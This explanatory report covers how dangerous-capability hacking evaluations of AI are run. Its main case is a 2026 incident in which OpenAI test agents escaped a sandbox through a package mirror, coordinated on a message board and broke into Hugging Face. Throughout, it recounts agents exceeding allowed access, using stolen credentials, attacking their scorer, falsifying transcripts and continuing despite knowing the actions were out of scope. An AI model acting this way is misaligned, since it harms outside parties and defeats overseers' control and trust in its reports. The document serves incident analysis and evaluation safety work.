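# Security of the test environment in dangerous capability evaluations of AI

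## How dangerous capability tests are run and why safeguards are switched off

A dangerous capability test checks whether an AI model can do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks. Developers like OpenAI and Anthropic run these tests before they release a model, as do government bodies like the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and outside companies that build or operate tests for the developers. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model and what protections it needs. Testers usually switch off some of the public version's safeguards because they want to know the most the model can do. They then rely on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep the model away from other systems.

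The practice is recent. OpenAI was running more than a hundred hacking exercises in 2024. Anthropic ran its first hacking tests in February 2025, when it gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 a set of 40 exercises, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026). Between July 21 and August 4, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that models under test had broken into real companies' systems or targeted real people. "What OpenAI was doing here was totally normal," Joshua Saxe, a security entrepreneur who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American. In his view, the difference was that the models had become capable enough for a faulty test to affect real systems.

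### One run from start to finish

Most hacking tests are capture-the-flag tasks, a format borrowed from human hacking competitions. The evaluators hide a piece of data, the flag, in a vulnerable system, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. The evaluation harness is everything around the model in such a test: the prompts, tools, containers, network, supporting services, scorer and logs. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), for example, is a benchmark built from 898 flaws in real software. OpenAI's models were working on it when they escaped their sandbox in July.

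A run begins with a prompt. In ExploitGym, the prompt briefly describes the environment and the goal, and the model also receives the source code of a program with a known flaw, an input that triggers the flaw, and a written explanation of it. Triggering a flaw typically just crashes the program or makes it misbehave, and the model must turn that into an attack that runs unauthorized code. Evaluators can also use the prompt to state the scope, meaning the systems and actions that the test permits, but they sometimes make mistakes. In the tests behind its July disclosure, Anthropic wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access, and it set no limits on where to look for the flag. The company thinks that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that in some runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude that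 no solution existed within the rules.

Models do not reliably follow even a well-written scope. In AISI's hacking tests, every model tried to take an out-of-scope or prohibited action in at least some runs, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

The model only produces text. An agent program, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI, carries out the commands in that text, returns the results to the model and asks for the next step. On ExploitGym, the agent program called GPT-5.5 an average of about 375 times per task. Errors at this stage are more likely to understate a model's ability than overstate it. Wang and colleagues noticed that Claude Opus 4.7 often stopped early after judging a flaw impossible to exploit, and it solved 7 tasks, compared with 15 for the older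 Opus 4.6. Time limits also lowered scores, as GPT-5.5 used up its two hours on 36% of the tasks.

Tools let the model act on a computer. OpenAI's test containers offered a command shell, Python, a browser and a package installer. In Inspect, AISI's software for running evaluations, the program that conducts the test also handles the model's tool calls, but AISI's *Sandboxing* documentation explains that the resulting shell commands or Python code very often need a separate, isolated environment. Without one, they would run on the evaluator's own machine, where the model might be able to reach the scorer and any stored passwords.

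That isolated environment is usually a container, a walled-off section of a computer with its own files and programs. ExploitGym uses two containers. The agent works in one, and the other holds the vulnerable program and the flag. The agent may only access the second from outside, as an unprivileged user. A container may fail to start, leaving the model with an unsolvable task, or a management interface on the host machine may be reachable from inside. AISI's guidance separates three kinds of isolation: limits on the tools a model may use, protection of the host, and control over the network. A harness can be strong on one of these and weak on another.

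The network is a recurring weak point in the 2026 cases. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI described a design that controlled each container's network boundary separately from the container itself, with rules that varied by workload. Some tasks ran without internet access, and others got limited browsing or package downloads. This is a sensible way to support many kinds of test, but a network rule can be wrong even when the container is sound, and the error may not be visible from inside the container.

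Supporting services exist because software work is hard without outside software. OpenAI did not want containers contacting public package registries directly, so it ran an internal mirror using JFrog's Artifactory. For some workloads it also provided a web cache, through which models could read internet content under central controls. Both services reduce direct outside connections, but they also concentrate the risk, since a package mirror must be reachable from the sandbox and can often reach the outside too. In July the mirror became the agents' main way out of the sandbox. A less obvious fault was that many workloads used the same credential for the mirror, so agents in runs that the evaluators considered separate could leave files for one another.

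When the model submits a flag, the scorer decides whether it has solved the task. A matching flag proves that the model got in somewhere, but not that it took the intended route. ExploitGym therefore adds a second stage, in which another AI agent reads the whole record of the run and judges whether the attack used the flaw in question. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted as successes because it had found a different way in for the other 90. Wang and colleagues checked two judge agents against human reviewers on 58 runs, and one agreed with the humans on all 58 and the other on 56. The 90 unplanned break-ins make it harder to compare models on one flaw, but they are the more informative number for anyone planning containment, because they show how readily a model departs from the route the test designer intended.

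The last part of the setup is the logs, which consist of the transcript of commands and reasoning and the records of network traffic. They help only if someone reads them. The earliest of the incidents Anthropic disclosed happened in April 2026, but the company found it only in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 runs. Anthropic concluded that monitoring runs live and reading transcripts or network logs more thoroughly could have exposed the problem sooner. AISI noticed its own incident within days because its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. It had no real-time monitor, a program that watches a run as it happens and can stop it.

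### Why the filters come off

A publicly released model typically has more than one layer of protection against misuse for hacking. Safety training teaches the model to decline certain requests. Cyber classifiers, which are separate filters that run alongside the model, block prohibited hacking requests and outputs. Developers may also monitor accounts and conversations. The classifiers are normally off during a dangerous capability test.

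Evaluators switch safeguards off because a refusal hides what a model can do. Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments under access programs in which OpenAI and Anthropic disable the filters for approved security researchers, and GPT-5.5 solved 120 tasks. When they switched OpenAI's default filters back on, the filters blocked every attempt, 88.2% of them before the model had used a single tool. In the remaining attempts, the agent made between four and five requests on average and never got past initial exploration. An evaluator who tested only the filtered version would have given a score of zero to one of the two strongest models in the study. That score would measure how well the filter works under the default prompt, not what a person could do with the model after getting around the filter.

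Release decisions also require an estimate of what a model can do without safeguards. OpenAI runs ExploitGym without its production classifiers to estimate a model's "maximal cyber capabilities" and to design safeguards to match. Similar reasoning appears earlier in the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for o1-preview and o1-mini, which OpenAI (2024) launched in September 2024. An internal Safety Advisory Group gave each model a risk level, from low to critical, both with and without its safety mitigations. Company policy barred further development of any model that still scored above "high" with the mitigations in place. This scheme requires testing without mitigations, because tests that include them cannot distinguish a weak model from a strong one behind a good filter.

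AISI gives the same justification for its own tests and extends it to internet access. It wanted conditions that matched what a capable human attacker could do, so it turned the classifiers off and left the internet on. It noted that both choices have been common practice in the field. A classifier that blocks the model's work directly distorts the result, but whether a model needs the live internet to show its ability depends on the task.

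Running a model without classifiers is also different from running a "helpful-only" model, which lacks safety training too. In Anthropic's three cases among the 2026 incidents, the Claude models ran without classifiers or the usual misuse monitoring but kept their safety training, so they were much closer to the released product than the phrase "safeguards off" suggests. OpenAI's 2024 tests included models closer to the helpful-only kind, which the company labeled "pre-mitigation." These were research versions that had not gone through the additional safety training of the launch models.

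Safety training can affect scores even when the classifiers are off. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.4 still refused to continue in 36 cases, and GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in 23. A test without classifiers can therefore understate what a model could do if someone trained the refusals away. The effect was probably small for GPT-5.4, given 898 tasks, but it may not be small for every model.

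Safety training did not keep the models out of real systems. Anthropic states that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behavior it found, and OpenAI's report makes a similar point about its models, which ran without the cyber safeguards, system prompts and automatic review of the public product. To measure capability, evaluators therefore remove a layer that would otherwise have caught a mistake in the network settings. Anthropic writes that testing without these safeguards is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained." Without the classifiers, a fault in the harness that might once have spoiled a test result can lead to a break-in at another company.

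### Escape, open path and permitted access

A model under test can come into contact with the real world by three routes, and the cases of 2026 include all of them.

In an escape, the model gets past isolation that was in place. The clearest example is OpenAI's July incident, in which the company's agents exploited a previously unknown vulnerability in the package mirror, reached the internet and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

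An open path is a human error in which the isolation that evaluators intended is missing, so the model does not have to break through anything to get out. Anthropic uses the term to distinguish its own incidents from OpenAI's. Its models reached the internet from test environments run by the security company Irregular because of a misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about. OpenAI's models were also tested in environments with this kind of fault. On July 29, Irregular told OpenAI about tests in which the model was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, although the environment provided it.

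With permitted access, evaluators deliberately connect the model to the internet and rely on the model or their instructions to keep it within scope. AISI used this arrangement and stressed that no model had escaped its sandbox. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) also distinguishes AISI's deliberately connected environment from the misconfigured one at Irregular. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that letting a model loose on the internet "has a blast radius." He also said that outside evaluators used to get about five weeks with a model before its launch and now sometimes get five days, which leaves less time to check these arrangements.

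The categories describe the test environment and do not cover how the model behaved once it was outside. Anthropic reported cases in which a model used an open path and treated everything it found as part of the exercise, and others in which the model identified the target as real and continued. Each category needs a different fix. Escapes call for stronger isolation and fewer shared services. Open paths mostly call for someone to test the connection before the run starts. Permitted access is harder to secure because the connection is intentional, so evaluators have to restrict what the model does with it.

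OpenAI's research environment allowed some workloads to browse through the web cache, while others on the same infrastructure were meant to have no internet access at all.

### Earlier episodes

The summer's incidents had precursors, and the people involved drew quite different conclusions from them.

The best-known incident happened in 2024, when OpenAI was testing the pre-mitigation version of o1-preview. OpenAI gave the model a capture-the-flag task that required it to attack software in a remote container, but a bug kept the container from starting. The model searched the network for the container and found the host machine's management interface, which a misconfiguration had left reachable. It used that interface to get the flag without attacking the intended software. This was an open path in the sense used here, although it led only to the evaluation host and not to the internet.

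OpenAI called the behavior benign and compared it to ordinary troubleshooting by a systems administrator. It said its infrastructure did not depend on the container or the virtual machine for security and had remained secure. Yet in the same passage, it saw elements of "instrumental convergence and power seeking", the tendency of an agent to gather resources because they help with almost any goal, because the model had found its task impossible, acquired more access and used it. Calling the behavior benign was reasonable given the model's weak hacking ability. The final o1-preview, which OpenAI judged about equal to the pre-mitigation version, solved 43% of high-school-level tasks, none at college level and 7.3% at professional level, with 12 attempts at each task. OpenAI rated the model's cybersecurity risk as low. In a second card, published that December for the finished o1, OpenAI (2024)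 reported that it had not seen the behavior again in its hacking tasks.

In that incident, a bug had made the task impossible, and a piece of infrastructure was within the model's reach. AISI found something similar two years later and wrote that near-impossible tasks probably push models toward more transgressive solutions. It cautioned that this could not be the full explanation, because in some runs the agent misbehaved even when it had all the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

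The second episode is described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, dated April 7, 2026. In a behavioral test, a simulated user told an earlier version of the model to try to break out of a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The computer was supposed to reach only a handful of approved services. The model gained broad internet access and sent the message, which the researcher received. Without being asked, it then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites.

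Anthropic took this more seriously than OpenAI had taken the o1 case. It described a "potentially dangerous capability" for getting around safeguards and called the public posting concerning. But it noted that the sandbox was separate from the machines that held the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and that the model had not shown it could reach those weights or any internal system. After reviewing this and other reckless acts by early versions, the company was fairly confident that the model had been trying to complete its tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden goal. It changed the training and considered the final version greatly improved.

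Two other findings in that card are more important. During training, the model occasionally bypassed network restrictions to download data that gave it a shortcut, though no one had asked it to escape. It tried this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. Those rates are low, but training involves a great many episodes. Outside testers also reported that an early version was very good at leaving a sandbox through known vulnerabilities or configuration errors, but found no new way out of a properly configured, fully patched one. That was somewhat reassuring in April, but three months later OpenAI's models found a previously unknown flaw in a supporting service and used it to leave their sandbox.

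On July 22, the day after OpenAI's disclosure, Xbow described in *The OpenAI and Hugging Face Incident* (2026) a laboratory trial from about seven months earlier. Xbow's AI agents probe clients' systems for security holes with the clients' permission, and the company was building a feature to show clients what an attacker could do after finding a hole. On the first trial, the staff forgot to turn the safety controls on. The agent found a vulnerability and collected credentials. It used them to enter a Slack workspace, where it mapped users and channels, and to see what it could reach in accounts on Amazon's cloud service. The case belongs with the open paths because the controls were left off by mistake.

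Xbow concluded that safety cannot depend on instructions to the agent. Its product now passes every action to a separate model for review, and a proxy, a checkpoint for network traffic, blocks connections to any system that the client has not authorized. Xbow sells this arrangement, and its blog post is the only first-hand account of the trial and leaves out whose Slack and Amazon accounts the agent entered. The conclusion is still plausible, because in two other cases nothing outside the model enforced the limit. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that there was no internet, and AISI assumed that models with safety training did not need to be told to leave real people alone.

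## OpenAI's models break out of a test and enter Hugging Face

OpenAI had barriers outside the model, but its agents got past them. In July 2026, agents in its hacking tests reached the internet through the package mirror, and between July 11 and 13 they took over part of Hugging Face's production systems, the live servers behind its public service. OpenAI noticed on July 19, six days after the last action Hugging Face recorded. OpenAI staff had already seen parts of the problem in late May, on June 27 and on July 5.

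### The intended isolation

Each run had its own container, which had no direct internet access and got its software packages from the mirror, JFrog's Artifactory. In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI says it had considered the risks of unauthorized outbound traffic, contact with prohibited destinations, and network activity that staff could not trace to a model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account published the same day, says the company had tested and validated the sandbox before the incident.

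The weak point was the mirror, which sat between the offline containers and the internet. Blocking a container's internet access but allowing the mirror's works only as long as the mirror fetches nothing but packages. Once an agent can make it fetch something else, the agent has internet access, even though its own container is still cut off. Artifactory is also a lot of software to trust with this role. The release notes of a single version list eight vulnerabilities that OpenAI staff are credited with finding, as the programmer Simon Willison pointed out in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a short post on Hugging Face's report of the same name.

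The shared login made the problem worse. Each run got new containers, but the mirror persisted between runs, so notes, stolen passwords and working methods could pass from one run to the next, and from training runs to tests. Using one login for many workloads also makes it harder to tell which run did what, although traceability was one of OpenAI's aims.

In its first public account, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) called the setup "a highly isolated environment." Hugging Face described the mirror as one of the agent's main permitted routes to the internet. Both descriptions are fair, because the containers were isolated but all depended on the mirror, which was connected to the internet.

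### From a blocked spreadsheet to an outage

The earliest trace is a file that an agent wrote to the mirror on April 20. OpenAI's account starts on May 8, in a training run that had begun the day before, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. An agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access, so the task was impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. The agent tried to get online through the mirror and failed, but it left a file there.

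On May 12 an agent in another training run was missing a protein database file. It left a note in the mirror asking other agents to upload the file. The next day, other agents found such notes and began to write their own, which turned the mirror into a message board. The shared login already let them write to the mirror, so they did not need to break into anything.

On May 26, some agents got the mirror to relay their requests to the internet, partly with information from the message board. Separately, other agents, in a workload that had permission to browse through the web cache, found six login tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed in public. They used the tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay there for further web requests. The central controls on the web cache had let them write as well as read. OpenAI has no evidence that this second episode is connected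 to the July intrusion that became public, but it shows that models in training were using other people's logins to write to an outside company's platform more than six weeks before that intrusion.

Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. The exploit stayed available. On June 11, according to Willison's timeline, OpenAI began training a "highly persistent" experimental model that could read the messages its predecessors had left. That description fits the internal research model that later did most of the damage. OpenAI confirms that it trained this model while the message board and the unintended internet access existed.

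On June 26 agents in an ExploitGym test made themselves administrators of the mirror and created their own account. The next day a security monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network and raised an alert. The responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and worked out that the agents were using the mirror as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to be stopped. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice.

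The agents continued for another week, until their traffic overloaded the mirror and took it down late on July 4. Responders investigating the outage on July 5 found the unauthorized account, repositories the agents had created and add-on programs that could run commands. They took the mirror offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By early July 6, a rebuilt mirror was running, and OpenAI had removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted what agents could request. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on July 6 and resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

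### From the restart to the disclosure

The repair seemed to work at first. About 12 hours after the rebuilt mirror came online, it rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses. But just after midnight UTC on July 8, less than 47 hours after the repair, agents reached the public bug tracker of an open-source project. Later that day the agents had a message board again, because the rebuilt mirror still accepted some kinds of writing without a login.

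On July 9 an agent gained full control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox, and a second agent did the same that night. The second agent then tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection, so it went through the mirror, using flaws that OpenAI had not yet found.

That day the agents also took control of a container outside OpenAI and worked from there. It belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. The customer was running an application for CyberGym, a hacking benchmark related to ExploitGym, and had left the application reachable without authentication. On July 10 one of the agents found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and posted them on the message board, where agents in other runs could see them.

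The agents entered Hugging Face on July 11. Early that morning, a production server returned some of its own secrets to one of them, and that afternoon they ran their first commands on a production server. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling a single server process to having administrator-level access in several clusters (groups of servers run as one system). By July 13, they had connected their outside base to Hugging Face's private network and downloaded source code.

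July 11 was a Saturday. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models to separate real signals from noise, flagged the intrusion, and the company cut it off on Monday, July 13. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, lists faster alerting among the improvements made afterwards, with serious alerts now reaching a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that the weekend slowed the response, though the company does not say by how much.

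Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack logs with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. As of July 16, Hugging Face had reported the case to law enforcement but still did not know which model had attacked it.

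OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 19, at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts connected with the mirror. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, and had come across the name of OpenAI's mirror in its investigation. The two companies discovered from these matches that they were working on the same incident.

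OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach on July 21. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company had described a separate case a day earlier, in which it paused a pre-release model that had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub.

### What the agents reached

At Hugging Face, agents ran code on 41 production servers that process datasets for the website. They gained full control of at least one underlying machine, administrator-level access to one connected cluster, and enough access to another to create a privileged workload. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts, and the company's private network, code repositories and internal messaging platform. They did much of this through a single compromised server, so the scale of the damage also depended on how much Hugging Face's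 servers could access.

The loss of customer data was small by comparison. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the summary of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which was published on July 27. According to that summary, the only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggest a link to ExploitGym or CyberGym. This fits the companies' shared view that the agents were looking for solutions to their test. The agent also read some operational records tied to search queries. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets.

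The internal research model was responsible for most of the intrusion, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol used a method the internal model had developed to break into a different production server, and copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. The incident therefore can't be attributed solely to one unusual prototype.

Other services were affected less. In a July 28 update, OpenAI said its models had used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four outside services during the incident. The models used one account as a relay and staging point and another for storage, and only read from the other two. They had also entered a few other accounts during other tests. Modal confirmed that its platform and its isolation between customers had not been compromised, so the damage there was limited to one customer's container. The agents also sent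 traffic through paste sites and screenshot services without breaking into them.

The agents also got further inside OpenAI than the early statements suggested. From July 9 they tried to make the mirror serve an altered copy of a test image, the template from which a container starts. They planted the copy, but OpenAI found no sign that any workload ran it. On July 19, agents running on another internal model found key material that earlier runs had left in the mirror and used it to regain administrator access. Agents then took over a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also created network entry points that may have exposed a limited part of the research infrastructure to internet traffic. OpenAI says none of this affected customer data or its products.

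That activity set off the alert on July 19, although it did not contribute to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore discovered the break-in through a separate intrusion into its own network. If the agents had not touched OpenAI's infrastructure after July 13, the company would have had to make the connection from Hugging Face's public statement or wait for Hugging Face to contact it.

### Where the accounts differ

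The two companies' accounts cover different periods of the same events. Hugging Face's reconstruction covers four and a half days, from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13. It is based largely on logs recovered from the agents' outside base and includes almost nothing about what happened inside OpenAI before then. OpenAI's account runs from April to July 20 and describes a containment problem that had gone on for about three months.

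The figure of about 17,600 actions includes only the attacker actions that Hugging Face could recover, and not all of them were aimed at Hugging Face. The true total may be higher because the logs were incomplete. Hugging Face sorted the recovered actions into about 6,280 clusters. A day-by-day breakdown in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts 3,779 actions on July 9, 1,135 on July 10 and 7,677 on July 11, the busiest day. The actions on July 9 and 10, more than a quarter of the total, came before the attacker obtained anything from a production server. The attacker spent roughly two and a half days inside Hugging Face's production systems, which was shorter than the whole campaign.

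Hugging Face writes about "the agent," as if a single attacker had planned everything. OpenAI describes many agents, in separate test runs on two models, that shared findings through the mirror. OpenAI's account is probably more accurate on this point because it could see the individual runs. Containing a single persistent attacker calls for a stronger sandbox, but containing runs that share findings also calls for separating the sandboxes from one another.

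A third difference concerns source code. On July 16, Hugging Face reported that it had checked its software supply chain (its container images and published packages) and found it clean. OpenAI adds that on July 13 an agent modified a private code repository, proposed a change to it and triggered the automated build process. The proposal was closed and nothing from it reached a release. Both statements can be true, but the agents came closer to Hugging Face's software than the company's report implies.

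OpenAI's account changed more than Hugging Face's did. Fortune (2026) contrasted the 23 pages that Hugging Face published in late July with the seven bullet points that OpenAI added to its earlier post. In those early statements, OpenAI said the models had reached the internet through one previously unknown flaw in the mirror. By August, its account included several flaws, a failed repair and internet access that went back to May. OpenAI had called the unnamed model "pre-release" on July 21, but a week later said it was a research prototype it had never intended to release. Early accounts of an incident are often incomplete, and OpenAI had labeled its findings preliminary. Still, its first version described only a sudden breakout by very capable models, without the fault that OpenAI had partly seen and then left open.

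Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recommends distinguishing between what the models did, what the surrounding system permitted, and what Hugging Face confirmed. What the system permitted received the least attention in July, and it is the part that evaluators can control.

### Which controls failed and which were missing

The sandbox's network controls worked as OpenAI had designed them. On July 9 they blocked a direct connection from an agent that already controlled the machine around its sandbox. The failure was in the exception OpenAI had made for the mirror. Stricter blocking of the container would not have helped while its requests could still go through the mirror.

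This is also why the repair of July 5 and 6 did not last. OpenAI fixed the flaw it had found and withdrew the shared login, but left the mirror between the sandboxes and the internet, so the agents needed only another flaw in the same program. After July 19, OpenAI blocked research containers from using the mirror and then removed it from their environment. It had enough evidence to do so two weeks earlier, when its responders established that agents had gained administrator control of the mirror. Cutting off the mirror would have delayed research, and a responder who believed that the known flaw explained everything might reasonably have decided against the delay, but the June 27 findings made that belief much harder to defend.

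OpenAI already had programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on the tests in this incident. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans quite openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI improved the programs after it knew what to look for, so the estimate does not show that the version it had in early July would have done as well.

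The alert of June 27 came within a day after the agents took over the mirror, and the responders correctly identified the test and the mirror's role. The mistake was letting the run continue, so an earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it needed clearer rules on when to escalate a warning and who may stop a run.

The response on July 19 was also slow against an attacker of this kind. Five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests. In that time, the agents read the 956 secrets and gained control of a machine underlying the mirror. OpenAI had no tool for halting every run of a given test at once, and it is now building one.

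The warnings also failed to reach the people who needed them. OpenAI writes that the existence of the message board was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detection and response at the time of the July outage. Yet one internal team had seen agents use it in late May, and the responders of June 27 had recognized what it was. OpenAI has not explained how this knowledge was lost within eight days. The June alert appears in the body of the August technical report but not in its table of key events, in the blog post OpenAI published the same day, or in Willison's timeline of the Black Hat talk. OpenAI also concedes more in the blog post, where it writes that early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, than in the technical report, where it writes that they "could have" done so.

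The alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 all fell on weekends. OpenAI does not mention staffing as a cause, and three dates are too few to show that it was. But test runs continue on weekends, so someone with the authority to stop them has to be available then too.

The last warning OpenAI missed was Hugging Face's public announcement on July 16 that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. Hugging Face said the system seemed to be built on tools for security research. Eleven days earlier, OpenAI had found agents in control of its own package mirror, and it had since resumed the tests involved. OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether its data was safe, but only found evidence three days later that its own models might be responsible.

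## How the same agents attacked the scoring of their test

The break-in at Hugging Face grew out of a larger project. Between July 8 and 13, the agents on the message board spent most of their joint effort trying to make their test's scorer accept answers they had not earned. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported this finding in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. Two of them are researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one is at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. OpenAI let them work in its offices for six days.

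### What a score on ExploitGym should establish

Of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, 520 concern ordinary programs from 161 software projects, 185 concern the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers, and 193 concern the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Academic researchers designed the benchmark, with feedback from staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The scorer has to establish that the model broke in and that it used the flaw named in the task. The flag is evidence of a break-in only if the model had no other way to learn it. Checking which flaw the model used depends on the record of the run. This check is needed because, in a few runs that Wang and colleagues examined, an agent decided that the flaw it had been given was useless and looked for new ones.

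If a model can obtain the right flag without breaking in, a high score may mean that it is a skilled attacker or that it found a shortcut. Evaluators can usually tell which by reading the transcript, but if the model can falsify the transcript too, they have nothing left to check the score against. The score can also be too low, because an agent that spends its time fooling the scorer may never try an attack it could have carried out. OpenAI designs safeguards to match these scores, so an error in either direction affects how well it protects the released model.

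### What the agents did

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym runs that began on July 7. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board by July 13. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The internal research model powered about 95% of those agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 5%.

The main board began on the evening of July 8, when an agent that had decided its task was impossible asked others for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary of the full report, writes that the agents had a universal cheat within four hours. They could work out the correct flag for any task without attacking the target program.

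As far as the investigators could establish, OpenAI had not put the second check in place, so an agent could have passed just by submitting the flag. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes the check, and expected a scorer to read their transcripts and fail them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the investigators as saying that nearly all of the agents' effort went into convincing the scorer that they had obtained the flag legitimately.

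The agents tried to swap the program under attack for an easier one, interfere with the scorer, and falsify the record of what they had done. One agent with a large budget handed out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Some agents risked or ended their own runs to gather information for the others. Wijk and colleagues never saw the swapped programs come into use. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside the runs shut them down. It is therefore unknown whether any of these plans would have produced a passing score.

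OpenAI instead says the agents were trying to find or steal solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and found that 97 had expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier runs. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. An AI model did this sorting, and the investigators had no time to check it. The two motives overlap, since the record of an earlier run might reveal both a solution and how the scorer had graded it. Still, the agents could already produce any flag they needed, which makes the scorer the more convincing explanation. Keeping solutions off the internet would therefore not have removed their reason to attack.

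The agents' written reasoning shows that many recognized the attack as out of scope. OpenAI had told them to use only the flaw named in the task and warned that other approaches would fail. One agent acknowledged that outside systems were off limits and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part, and a third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. Across all the transcripts, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human and none that did. OpenAI has not published the prompt, as Forlini points out, so outsiders can't see whether it included anything about systems beyond the target.

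### False entries in the transcripts

Agents falsified command results in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts the investigators reviewed, a little over 7%. At least 20% of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Every falsification that Wijk and colleagues found was a small test and easy to spot. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but could not rule them out because good falsifications are hard to detect. Agents also tried to change entries already in the record, but apparently had not succeeded by July 13.

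OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. This appears to contradict the investigators, who found the false results in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. But OpenAI's scorer did not read transcripts, so false entries could not change a score. The results were also already false when the system recorded them, so an unaltered transcript could still contain them. Agents did edit some activity logs within their reach, but the transcripts did not come from those logs, and the investigators found no transcript in which an agent had successfully changed an earlier entry.

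OpenAI's statement is harder to reconcile with the use of monitors, because a monitor that read these transcripts would have seen the same false results unless it also had a separate record of the commands that really ran. OpenAI does not explain which logs it means. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit. They do offer some reassurance that an agent's preparations for falsifying a result remained visible in its transcript. They also found no sign that agents had manipulated their written reasoning, where they discussed the tampering openly. OpenAI's statement is therefore credible for scores and for later edits to the transcripts, but it does not show that the transcripts reliably record every command.

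According to both accounts, the agents tried to fool automated checks but rarely tried to deceive people. The exceptions Wijk and colleagues found were fairly minor. In one, an agent wrote a harmless-sounding description for a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository.

### The limits of the investigation

OpenAI planned a single two-day visit. During that visit, from July 29 to 31, the investigators started with about 80 transcripts and later received about 200 more. They received the full contents of the message board late on the last day. After a second visit on August 5 and 6, they concluded that they were still missing most of the relevant activity, and OpenAI's own check estimated that they had roughly 30% of it. OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had, for a third visit on August 15 and 16. This time the investigators picked 100 messages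 at random and could trace 99 to an agent in their data. They discovered the successful falsifications, one of their report's most important findings, only on this last visit.

OpenAI set the dates in scope as June 26 to July 13, and almost all the data came from July 7 or later. That left out the July 19 intrusion into OpenAI's own network and the training runs in which agents had first used a message board. The agreement also excluded the questions of whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how the behavior had arisen in training and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The investigators could not run the internal research model, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too, so they could read what its agents had done but could not change the test to see whether the behavior changed.

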